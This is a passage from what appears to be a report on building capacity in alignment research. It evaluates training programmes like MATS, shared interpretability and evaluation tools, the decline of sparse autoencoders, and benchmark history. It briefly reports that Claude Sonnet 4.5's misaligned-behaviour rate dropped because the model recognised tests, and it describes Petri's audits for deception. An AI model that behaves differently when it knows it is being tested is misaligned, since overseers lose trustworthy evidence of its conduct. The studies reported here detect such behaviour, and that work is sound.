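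Computing power is a bigger problem for anyone applying the result to alignment. Waldinger warns that losing equipment may do more lasting harm in fields that now depend on expensive machines such as particle accelerators. Much alignment research is in that position, since even able researchers cannot study a large model they cannot afford to run. The universities also got their buildings back, so the study shows that science recovers from a temporary loss of equipment. It does not support cutting the computing budget to pay for training.

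Waldinger measured how much scientists published, not how well they absorbed new ideas. The study is also about losing established scientists, and the damage done by dismissing Max Born is weak evidence about the value of giving a recent graduate twelve weeks of training.

### How alignment training works

Most people start with a reading group at their university or an online course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs some of the best-known courses, which introduce the main arguments and methods. Bootcamps such as ARENA then teach the programming needed to train language models and study their internal workings. Mentored fellowships come next, in which trainees do their own research under someone experienced. Few people go through every stage. Chris Clay collected the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine of the later-stage programmes, and only 12 percent had done another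 fellowship first.

MATS, which began in late 2021, is the best documented of the fellowships. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. It offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing power, housing, meals, a mentor and a research manager to help keep the project on track (MATS, 2025). When it advertised those places, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers. About 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security.

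MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that by September 2026, 631 people had taken part and had produced more than 220 papers, and 75 percent of alumni worked in the field. The first two figures are higher than before. The third has dropped from 80 percent, but this does not necessarily mean that results are getting worse, since the new figure seems to include recent graduates who may still be looking for work. MATS has also moved to three cohorts a year and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations. For winter 2027, it offers technical fellows up to $16,000 of computing power a month, more than three times the earlier budget, which fits the suspicion that talent alone is not enough.

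About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A language model first removed those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research, technical and soft skills (MATS, 2026). The roughly 600 highest scorers could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers.

Twelve weeks is a short time to do research. In 2024, MATS questioned fellows who had stayed on for a four-month extension, and they generally felt they had only begun to build momentum in the main programme, which then lasted ten weeks. By the end of the extension, about three quarters of them had published a paper, a blog post or code. Much of the learning therefore probably happens during the extension, which most fellows now get.

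MATS lists sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment among the research topics its fellows helped develop. Its alumni therefore contributed to both the slow and the fast case, which is the most direct sign that a training programme can help a field take up new ideas. But the list includes only successes, and other people might have done the same work without MATS.

### Whether the training makes a difference

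A programme that accepts about one applicant in eighteen will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. The surveys meant to show whether the training helped rely mostly on alumni's own answers.

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts and got 72 replies, a 46 percent response rate. Of those who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment, including 29 percent who were doing so independently. Since most alumni did not reply, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them did. When asked about their publications, 78 percent of respondents said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but those two answers express quite different degrees of confidence. It may be more revealing that 30 percent said they would have taken part without any stipend,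 since people that keen might well have found their way into alignment research anyway.

MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 survey, but it warns that they came mainly from engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper limit. The breakdown by cohort also looks unreliable. In the latest cohort, 94 percent of respondents are recorded as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap heavily or the coding contains errors.

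Alumni in the survey most often said they had gained better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The written summary wrongly ranks skills below connections and credentials, although those do outnumber skills when added together. The difference matters for absorptive capacity because a better CV or reference may get someone a job without adding to what anyone in the field knows. Connections do add to that capacity, because they help an idea reach someone who can use it.

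In 2023 Coefficient Giving, a large funder of alignment research and training, asked a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding, and a quarter named a university group. Respondents had no list to choose from, which makes it hard to believe that the programmes were irrelevant.

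But the survey reached only people who had entered the field or come close. Someone who went to a reading group for a term and then chose another career would not be in it. An influence can also be important without being necessary. If every interested student joins the local group, most future researchers will remember it as important, including those who would have become researchers without it.

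Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and ARENA, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Different programmes may also be counting some of the same successes, since about a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship.

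Thomas-Walters points out that getting someone a job adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The same conditions apply to the common argument that recruiting one good researcher multiplies a recruiter's impact. Programmes have asked alumni about the first condition, but none of the 17 has published anything on the second, which would require asking employers.

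### A fair comparison

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off score, on the assumption that they are about equally able. The comparison would check who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Much of this employment information is public, so it would not depend on anyone answering a survey.

The idea is good, but it would need adapting for MATS. In 2026 the central score only decided who could apply to mentors, and MATS found that mentors almost never ranked applicants who had barely passed. Applicants just above the cutoff would therefore nearly always have been rejected, like those just below it. A better comparison is at the end of each mentor's list, where MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare the last applicants each mentor accepted with the first ones waitlisted, and should group them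 by their original rank, since some waitlisted applicants may later have got a place.

If 75 percent of applicants with offers ended up in the field, comparing all of them with everyone on the waiting list would reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. To detect a smaller difference, or to compare only applicants close to the cut-off, MATS would have to combine several cohorts. Rejected applicants can join other fellowships, so the result would show the value of MATS over an applicant's next-best option, which may be nearly as good. A funder needs that figure to decide whether to expand MATS, but not to decide whether to fund fellowships at all.

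Choosing at random among the strongest applicants would give cleaner results. When a commenter proposed this, MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, objected that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so even slightly worse fellows in one cohort could be a significant loss. MATS's data weaken the objection. In three cohorts, information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that ranking the top fifth of applicants in fine detail is "largely guesswork". If so, a lottery among applicants whom a mentor finds hard to separate would lower the quality of fellows very little.

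Whichever group serves as the comparison, an evaluator should measure more than employment in AI safety. Employment shows whether the field has grown, but a funder of absorptive capacity also wants to know whether the people in it can absorb more new ideas. To test this, both groups could take the blind sorting test or try to replicate a result from outside their specialty in a fixed time.

### Depth, breadth and whom to admit

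A short programme has time for depth or breadth but not both, so each trainee should do one project properly. The field also needs varied knowledge, and the easiest source is what trainees learned before they arrived. Someone with five years of statistics or neuroscience already knows things that a short programme has no time to teach.

MATS's scoring in 2026 worked against applicants from outside the mentor's field. Research skills made up half of an applicant's score on the main technical track, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent field and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An otherwise perfect applicant from a distant field would score 80 out of 100. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, these multipliers are close to the best possible for predicting whom mentors will choose. Mentors have good reason to choose people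 who can be productive on their projects within weeks, but nobody has tested whether the same people would be good at recognising an unfamiliar idea five years later.

To its credit, MATS explicitly invites applications from technical researchers with no background in machine learning. It could also reserve perhaps one place in ten for people with deep experience in a distant field, drop the multiplier for them, and track their results separately. If they do much worse, the programme will have lost little and learned that the discount was justified.

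In the same analysis, mathematical ability helped predict which of the 480 final-stage applicants mentors ranked, while skill in machine learning engineering did not. An online coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards. These results suggest that, past a certain level, more practice with current tools is not what makes a good researcher, though they do not show that engineering is unimportant, since everyone studied had already passed a technical screen. In the 2024 extension, fellows also struggled more with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming.

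A cohort can be too narrow even if each fellow has a sensible project. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 52 percent of fellows' presentations involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Interpretability may well have been the best choice at the time, but a field that trains half its newcomers in one area has fewer people who could notice when another becomes important.

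MATS chooses projects through what it calls a "chain of trust", in which it selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select the projects. This lets staff support research outside their expertise, and it probably keeps out a lot of bad work. But people at each step tend to pick what they already understand, so an approach with no supporters among the advisers has little chance of getting in. A funder could pay for a few mentors chosen by people outside the chain, such as a panel of statisticians or cognitive scientists.

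Mixed cohorts are another easy way to add variety. In the 2024 survey, 82 percent of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentors. Fellows who work beside people on other agendas learn whom to ask about those agendas, even if they never master the material.

The choice between newcomers and experienced scientists also depends on the variety of scientific backgrounds they bring. Newcomers cost less and have more working years ahead of them, unless AI systems overtake them first. Of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 40 percent had no degree above a bachelor's and only 20 percent had a PhD. Newcomers can learn alignment quickly, but few have deep knowledge of another science, and even fewer could get a response from a leading figure in that science.

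An experienced scientist brings both, but lacks local knowledge of alignment. A year in an alignment group, working with one of its junior researchers, seems a more promising way to gain it than twelve weeks in a cohort of recent graduates. The scientist learns what the group needs, and the junior researcher learns enough of the other science to become the informed listener that every gatekeeper depends on. Waldinger's results suggest that an eminent scientist who stays may also attract others, though that might not happen if the scientist's reputation counts for little in alignment.

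### Mentors as the limit

By one count, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in September 2025. The count covers staff at organisations known for such work and misses many people at universities, so the real numbers are higher. If the count's 21 percent yearly growth has continued, the 2026 figure would be about 750, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. Many of them work on policy or other subjects, but even if only a third want technical jobs, that is about five people for every new post in the count.

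Some fellows already had trouble finding work two years earlier. Five months after the 2024 extension, 3 of the 18 who answered MATS's follow-up were unemployed. The number is small, but it fits Żurek's view that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and needs junior researchers less. A few alumni also go on to make AI more capable, which makes it worse to train people the field has no room for.

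Good mentors are hard to replace. MATS alumni said that the least helpful mentors were generally those with little time or little mentoring experience. In 2026 the programme had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so it cannot grow much without finding more mentors or assigning more fellows to each. Assigning more fellows to each mentor would let the programme easily report more graduates, but each would have learned less.

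If a shortage of mentors limits the field, funders should pay for mentors' time. A grant could release a senior researcher from other duties for one day a week, or fund a promising alumnus to supervise a first fellow alongside an experienced mentor. Research managers can take over planning, feedback on drafts and career advice. Fellows in the 2024 extension found research managers more helpful than during the main programme, largely because their mentors were less involved by then. But research managers cannot teach fellows a mentor's sense of which results to believe, which is probably the part of a mentor's knowledge that matters most when an idea is unfamiliar.

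Many new mentors will be former fellows, as some already are. Recruiting former fellows is the fastest way to add mentors, but it carries the same risk as German universities hiring their own students. Each generation passes on its blind spots along with its skills. Funders should therefore count how many mentors trained in another field, as well as the total.

### Signs that training teaches only current methods

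A training programme can look successful for years while teaching only the field's current methods. Its graduates publish because reviewers know those methods, and they find jobs because employers use them. The weakness appears only when the methods change, and by then it is too late to train those graduates differently.

An evaluator could test for it earlier, with an experiment like the one on Pascal and LISP. Recent graduates and people from the waiting list would do two tasks with the same AI tools, spending a week on each. The first task would use a method the programme teaches. The second would need a method from another field, taken from a recent paper that nobody in either group had seen. If graduates do better on both tasks, they have learned something general, but if they do better only on the first, the programme has taught them a technique. No programme has reported such a test,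 and the second task would be hard to design, since both groups would fail if the paper were too far from what they knew.

The organisers can do a quicker check on the teaching materials by asking, for each exercise, what useful knowledge a student would keep if researchers abandoned the method. Consider two exercises that might each take an afternoon. A student who trains a sparse autoencoder by running someone else's code would keep very little. A student who first makes artificial data with known features, and then checks whether the autoencoder recovers them, learns how to test any method meant to find hidden structure.

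Alumni records show the same thing, but only two or three years after a cohort finishes, when an evaluator can count how many members have published work using a method the programme did not teach. The evaluator needs to compare this count with one for established researchers over the same period, because in a quiet few years hardly anyone changes methods. The records are most informative when a popular method falls out of favour. If most of the people trained in it move on to other methods, their training has stayed useful. If many leave the field or keep defending the method, the programme trained them for direct research, and its funder should judge it by the results they produced while the method was still useful.

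## Building shared tools that outlast one method

Even a researcher with the right background has to try a new idea to find out whether it works. If that means spending months writing software first, most people will wait for somebody else to do it. A shared tool, such as a program that records what happens inside a language model, makes new ideas quicker to try. In Leahy and Neary's notation, it lowers δ, the difficulty of learning from outside work, for everyone who uses it.

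Shared tools also set a standard format, so that when two groups report a score, they have measured the same thing. They make it easier for outsiders to enter the field, too. A statistician who can load a model and record its activity in ten lines of code can test an idea without first joining an alignment group.

### What shared materials did for other sciences

Biologists often need the cells or microbes that an earlier paper used. The original laboratory may refuse to share them, or send a contaminated sample. Walter Nelson-Rees and collaborators found that an aggressive cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of cell lines widely used in the 1970s, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

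Biological resource centres collect such materials, check their identity and supply them to other scientists. The benefit is hard to measure because the centres tend to hold the most important materials anyway. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying three collections that moved to the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection, for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. Two moved because their host institutions were short of money, and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Furman and Stern found 108 articles that first described the materials and paired each with a similar article, usually from the same journal and year.

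After the move, citations to the 108 articles rose by 57 to 135 percent, depending on the statistical method. The increase was about 40 percent at first and more than 125 percent after ten years. Scientists could get these materials before the move, so the gain presumably came from the centre's checking, storage and distribution.

Much of the new interest came from outsiders. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98 percent. Citations from articles that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150 percent, while citations from single-subject articles fell slightly. The articles that gained most had received a moderate number of citations before the move, so a centre that kept only famous materials would lose much of the benefit. One microbe from the hot springs of Yellowstone had no known practical use when the American Type Culture Collection received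 it. More than 15 years after its discovery, Kary Mullis used it to develop PCR, now the standard way to copy DNA.

Furman and Stern also roughly estimated that adding a material to a centre cost at most about $10,000, and that the extra citations cost between a third and a tenth as much as citations from new research grants. This comparison assumes that a citation is worth the same in both cases.

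DuPont controlled the patents on two important ways of genetically engineering mice, and academics who used them needed costly licences and had to report to the company every year. After DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in the late 1990s, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared papers about mice covered by the agreements with papers about other mice, before and after the change.

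Follow-on research increased significantly for the mice that became easier to get. Lecture slides from the Collège de France attribute the increase to authors and institutions that had never cited the original paper, and to work with new keywords or in new journals. The published study found no fall in the creation of new mice, which cheaper access might have discouraged.

Cheap instruments can also change who works together. Microsoft sold the Kinect, a motion sensor, for playing video games. When hackers opened it up to other uses, the cost of motion sensing suddenly dropped. Teodoridis, in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that research teams then had less need for specialists in motion sensing, and that specialists from other areas became more involved.

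Unlike mice and cells, software can be copied for free, so an alignment tool that is already free to download can't bring the gains that came from ending a shortage. The gains from checking and preservation are more likely to apply.

### What alignment researchers share now

Open-weight models are the closest thing alignment research has to the shared cell lines used in biology. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with suitable computers can run the model, look inside it or train it further. People who have downloaded a copy can keep using it even if the company stops offering the model, whereas they would lose access to a model offered only online.

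These models let researchers check a claim quickly. On November 10, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argued that researchers can understand language models through their individual neurons. Its measurements of how few neurons a model needs at a time all came from one model. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported similar measurements for 23 open models from several developers.

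The weights alone are awkward to work with, because developers lay out their models differently. TransformerLens gives the parts of many open models the same names, so a newcomer can record a model's internal activity, change it and see how the output changes. nnsight supports similar experiments but runs the model's original code, which makes it easier to use with an unfamiliar design. It also connects to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs large open models for researchers who don't have the hardware.

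Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for testing what models do. The user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the test and saves a full record. Another group can repeat the test on a different model with very little extra work.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates audits of a model's behaviour. The user describes a situation in plain English, such as an office assistant that discovers fraud. One AI model then plays the people and software in that situation, the model under test responds, and another model scores the conversation for deception and other bad behaviour. A psychologist with a theory about when models flatter people could test it with little programming.

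Download counts are an unreliable measure of how much people use these tools, because they include automatic installations by servers that test other software. A funder would learn more by sampling recent papers and recording which tools they used and whether any of the authors were new to alignment.

### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoder tools

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, became popular after Bricken and colleagues published their results in October 2023. Researchers soon built tools around them. SAELens was a library for training sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope offered hundreds of already trained ones for a family of open models, and the website Neuronpedia showed each feature alongside text that activated it.

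Developers mostly judged a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it could rebuild a model's activity from a small number of features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this research and came to regret how it had measured progress. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that better scores taught the team little about what the method could do, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

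The team learned more once it applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs on several other tasks too. In a blog post about that work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win" and describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a good alternative.

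Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not make a better detector, so the test was a poor measure of whether the method had found the right features. Marks saw more promise in cases where nobody has the labelled examples that a probe needs. The objection seems fair for the single test, but a team member replied that several other attempts had also failed, and that the few successes were contrived or mostly involved discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for that kind of discovery. It cut back its research on them because it didn't think they were useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

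In 2026, several researchers returned to individual neurons, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to improve on. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons it studied.

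Changes in models explain part of the difference, but Cammarata also blames poor tools. One neuron that responded to the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool didn't reveal this because it showed only the preceding text. A limitation of a display can therefore be mistaken for a property of neural networks.

In November, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), one of them in the company's fellowship programme, came to similar conclusions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases sampled. In Part 2, they steered models with neurons about as well as with methods that need training, though neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

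The results from inneratom-ai are less encouraging. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 37.9 percent of its neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), while the largest needs 21.5 percent. But the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons, so researchers would have far more to follow even if each one were easy to understand.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had shifted away from trying to understand models completely and towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. In just over three years, researchers had taken up sparse autoencoders, lost much of their enthusiasm for them, gone back to neurons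 and begun to question the goal of complete understanding.

### What researchers could still use

Much of the software remained useful through all this. The table gives a rough division.

| Part of the toolkit | Use without sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Needed for almost any study of a model's internals |
| Code that reads and changes internal activity | Probes, steering and studies of neurons |
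| Saved records of internal activity | Other methods, but only for the same model and layer |
| Displays of text that activates a feature | The same display for neurons |
| Trained sparse autoencoders | None |
| Scores for rebuilding activity from few features | Very little |

The website Neuronpedia is a good example of a reusable display. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens, a way of turning a model's internal activity into words, in *Circuits Updates* and put an interactive demonstration of it on Neuronpedia.

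Researchers' skills carried over as well. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers identified a pattern of activity that accompanied this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best version of the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. But the work needed people who knew how to change a model's internal activity, and some of them had learned how by working on methods that are now less popular.

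Saving a model's internal activity is a more doubtful investment. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, produces 4,096 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a billion tokens fill about 8 terabytes, and the files are no use for studying the next model. Funding code that regenerates the files, and sharing a small sample for checking, is usually better.

### Which tools to fund

Funders should first pay for access to models and for software that reads model activity, runs tests and displays results, because nearly every method needs these. A tool for a single method may also be worth building, but funders should pay for it from the budget for direct research on that method and expect it to last two or three years at most. A program that handles every model is often slower and harder to learn than one written for a single job, but developers can avoid some of this by building simple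 tools on top of general ones. The auditing tool Petri runs on Inspect, for example, so if auditors find a better approach than Petri's, they can keep using Inspect.

Maintenance needs its own funding. Furman and Stern point out that each researcher gets only a small share of the benefit from checking knowledge and making it accessible, so researchers will do too little of it on their own. The collections they studied had to move when money ran short or a scientist left, and an alignment library that a doctoral student maintains in the evenings is just as vulnerable. If nobody updates it, it won't support new models, and its users may keep studying old ones because that is easier.

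Maintainers also need time to check that a tool works correctly. A bug can spread through a field much as HeLa did. If a library mislabels one layer of a popular model, every paper that relies on that label may be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Whenever maintainers change the code, they should at least run an automatic test that each model produces the same outputs inside the tool as outside it. Funding two engineers for three years, with a plan for who takes over afterwards, would probably improve reliability more than funding another round of new features.

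A funder can test whether a tool is likely to outlast current methods by asking two researchers from outside the development team to add a method its designers didn't know about, one newer than the tool's last major release. The researchers try to reproduce one published result with that method, using the documentation and whatever AI coding assistants they normally use. If this takes more than a few days, or they have to rewrite the core of the program, the design depends too heavily on older methods.

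The new method must be different enough to make the test worthwhile. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes a large family of "lenses" that turn a model's activity into something people can read, usually a ranking of words. The J++ lens would be too easy a test for a tool that already handles the J-lens, because it was designed as a direct replacement. A better choice is the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one language model to describe another model's activity in ordinary prose and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. A program built for numbered lists of features would have no place to put a paragraph. Outsiders could attempt this test now, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open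 models.

### When everyone uses the same easy tool

A convenient tool can draw researchers towards the questions it handles well and away from more important ones. This may have happened with sparse autoencoders. Once the software was easy to get, a researcher could always design a variant and publish a slightly better score, whether or not the score meant much. Exciting early results and the hope of a complete explanation of how models work probably attracted researchers too.

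Murray and colleagues found the opposite with mice, where easier access led to more varied research. One explanation is that scientists can use the same mouse to study many different questions, whereas a trained sparse autoencoder offers one way of describing one part of one model. If so, general tools should narrow a field less than specialised ones. But even a general tool can influence what people study. A library that works best with small models will encourage research on them. Google DeepMind warns that most interpretability methods struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, which often involves large models acting over many steps.

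Developers can reduce the problem by including simple alternatives in the same package. If the early libraries had trained a linear probe on the same data by default, their users might have noticed months earlier that the probe often did better. Google DeepMind now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and to try more complicated ones only if those fail.

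A funder could also count how many of fifty recent papers using a popular tool address a question that its tutorials don't cover. If very few do, the funder should reserve some grants for questions that no existing tool handles. Those projects will be slower and produce fewer papers, so the funder shouldn't judge them by the publication rate of researchers who use existing tools.

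## Designing benchmarks that can reveal an unexpected advance

Tools make it easier to try an unfamiliar method, but researchers still need a way to tell whether it worked. A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule that lets people compare very different methods. Benchmarks help most with recognizing an advance, because people can see from the scores that a method they don't understand has beaten the ones they do, which gives them a reason to learn it.

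*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes an early example from speech recognition. In 1987, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest between a program built on hand-written rules and one built on statistics. Each transcribed new recordings and was scored on the share of words it got right. Linguists had derided the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when DARPA invited five more teams. The score was crude and ignored meaning and grammar, but it settled an argument that years of debate had not resolved.

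### ImageNet in 2012

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, then ran them on new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the percentage for which all five were wrong.

The lowest error rate in the ImageNet image classification contest was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4 percent. The next four teams had error rates between 26.2 and 29.6 percent. Because the leading established methods performed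 so similarly, a lead of almost ten points was hard to attribute to luck or careful tuning.

Within a year, the vast majority of entrants were using deep neural networks. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later winning error rates as 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person. The organisers then retired that part of the contest.

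Few researchers had expected this. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) explains that many considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. AlexNet came with no theory that answered these objections. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), while LeCun's network had about 10,000.

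The contest could reveal this advance only because of earlier work by other people. A small group that included Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had kept studying neural networks while they were out of fashion. Andrew Ng and students had shown that graphics chips, made for video games, could train networks much faster. ImageNet's creators had paid online workers to label its images, at rates that some of the researchers later regretted. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, might well have failed to reveal the advance, because it had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 photographs in 2010, and neural networks gained more from large datasets than other methods did.

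### CASP and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have tried for half a century to predict that shape from the chain's sequence. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress that did not hold up in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of them had probably "predicted" shapes they already knew. John Moult and others started a contest called CASP in 1994 to prevent this. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have not published, and sometimes have not finished working out. Entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and independent assessors judge the predictions without knowing who made them.

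The main score, GDT-TS, compares the predicted position of one carbon atom in each link of the chain with its true position. It averages the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. A prediction that scores near 20 is largely random, and one that scores above 95 is as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

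For a long time CASP mostly documented failure. In 1994 the predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random, and overall progress nearly stopped between the 2002 and 2016 contests. A newcomer, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, won in 2018 but had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of 92.4. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60. The gap also appears on another measure, where 1 is perfect. *Protein Structure Prediction* gives AlphaFold 2 an average of 0.91 and the leading academic group 0.74.

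The predictions were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, thought the anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues tested this with a protein whose shape they had failed to work out from X-ray data for almost ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, they solved it easily. The other entries were too inaccurate in their details to be much help.

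AlphaFold 2 also depended on earlier work. It was trained on public collections of protein sequences and structures that had taken decades and billions of dollars to assemble. Researchers had suspected since the first CASP that when two parts of a protein tend to mutate together, they probably touch. By about 2010 they had methods to separate such contacts from coincidental patterns, and in 2017 they showed that deep learning did this better. Mohammed AlQuraishi had publicly proposed training the whole prediction process as one network, and a technique called attention came from language processing. DeepMind needed people who could combine all this, but it did not have to collect the data or persuade biologists to accept a new test.

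The CASP contest added RNA, a related kind of molecule, in 2022. In the 2024 contest, with 42 RNA targets, deep learning still did no better than older methods, and both did badly unless a similar structure was already known. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) think the most likely reason is that scientists have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. A funder who pays for a benchmark may therefore also have to pay for collecting data.

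### When a benchmark narrows a field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking eventually turned machine learning into a monoculture. Once researchers needed the highest accuracy to publish in the best venues, their safest choice was to take the leading method and improve it slightly. Accuracy scores did not measure whether a method was explainable, simple or able to learn from few examples. After 2012, research on deep learning grew rapidly while research on other methods continued at about the same rate, so the other methods' share of the field shrank. A later paper on the same history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep networks are hard to understand, so reviewers had little to judge them by except their scores.

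Protein research seems to have gone the same way. In 2024 the large majority of methods at CASP incorporated some version of AlphaFold. Those methods also performed better, though, and a few of the most promising results came from combining AlphaFold with older physics-based methods.

The argument is convincing about how a field can narrow, but it doesn't show that benchmarks make this inevitable. Machine learning had benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, and several families of methods flourished during that time. Koch and Peterson credit this variety to peer review, mathematical theory and the limited computing power of the day. They also say that large datasets, graphics chips and technology companies' money helped deep learning take over. Neural networks were themselves an unfashionable approach that gained attention because of a benchmark. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning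 Benchmarks* accepts much of the case against benchmarks, including that they favour large companies, but calls their success as a driver of progress undeniable. The danger for alignment is greatest if publication and funding depend on one score. Research on sparse autoencoders had a milder version of this problem when people kept improving a reconstruction score that gave them little information.

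A second objection is that a safety benchmark may measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of language models. They took the models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the single weighted combination that captured most of the differences between models. For the 26 chat models it captured 70.8 percent of the variation. This became each model's capabilities score. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by that score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

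ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

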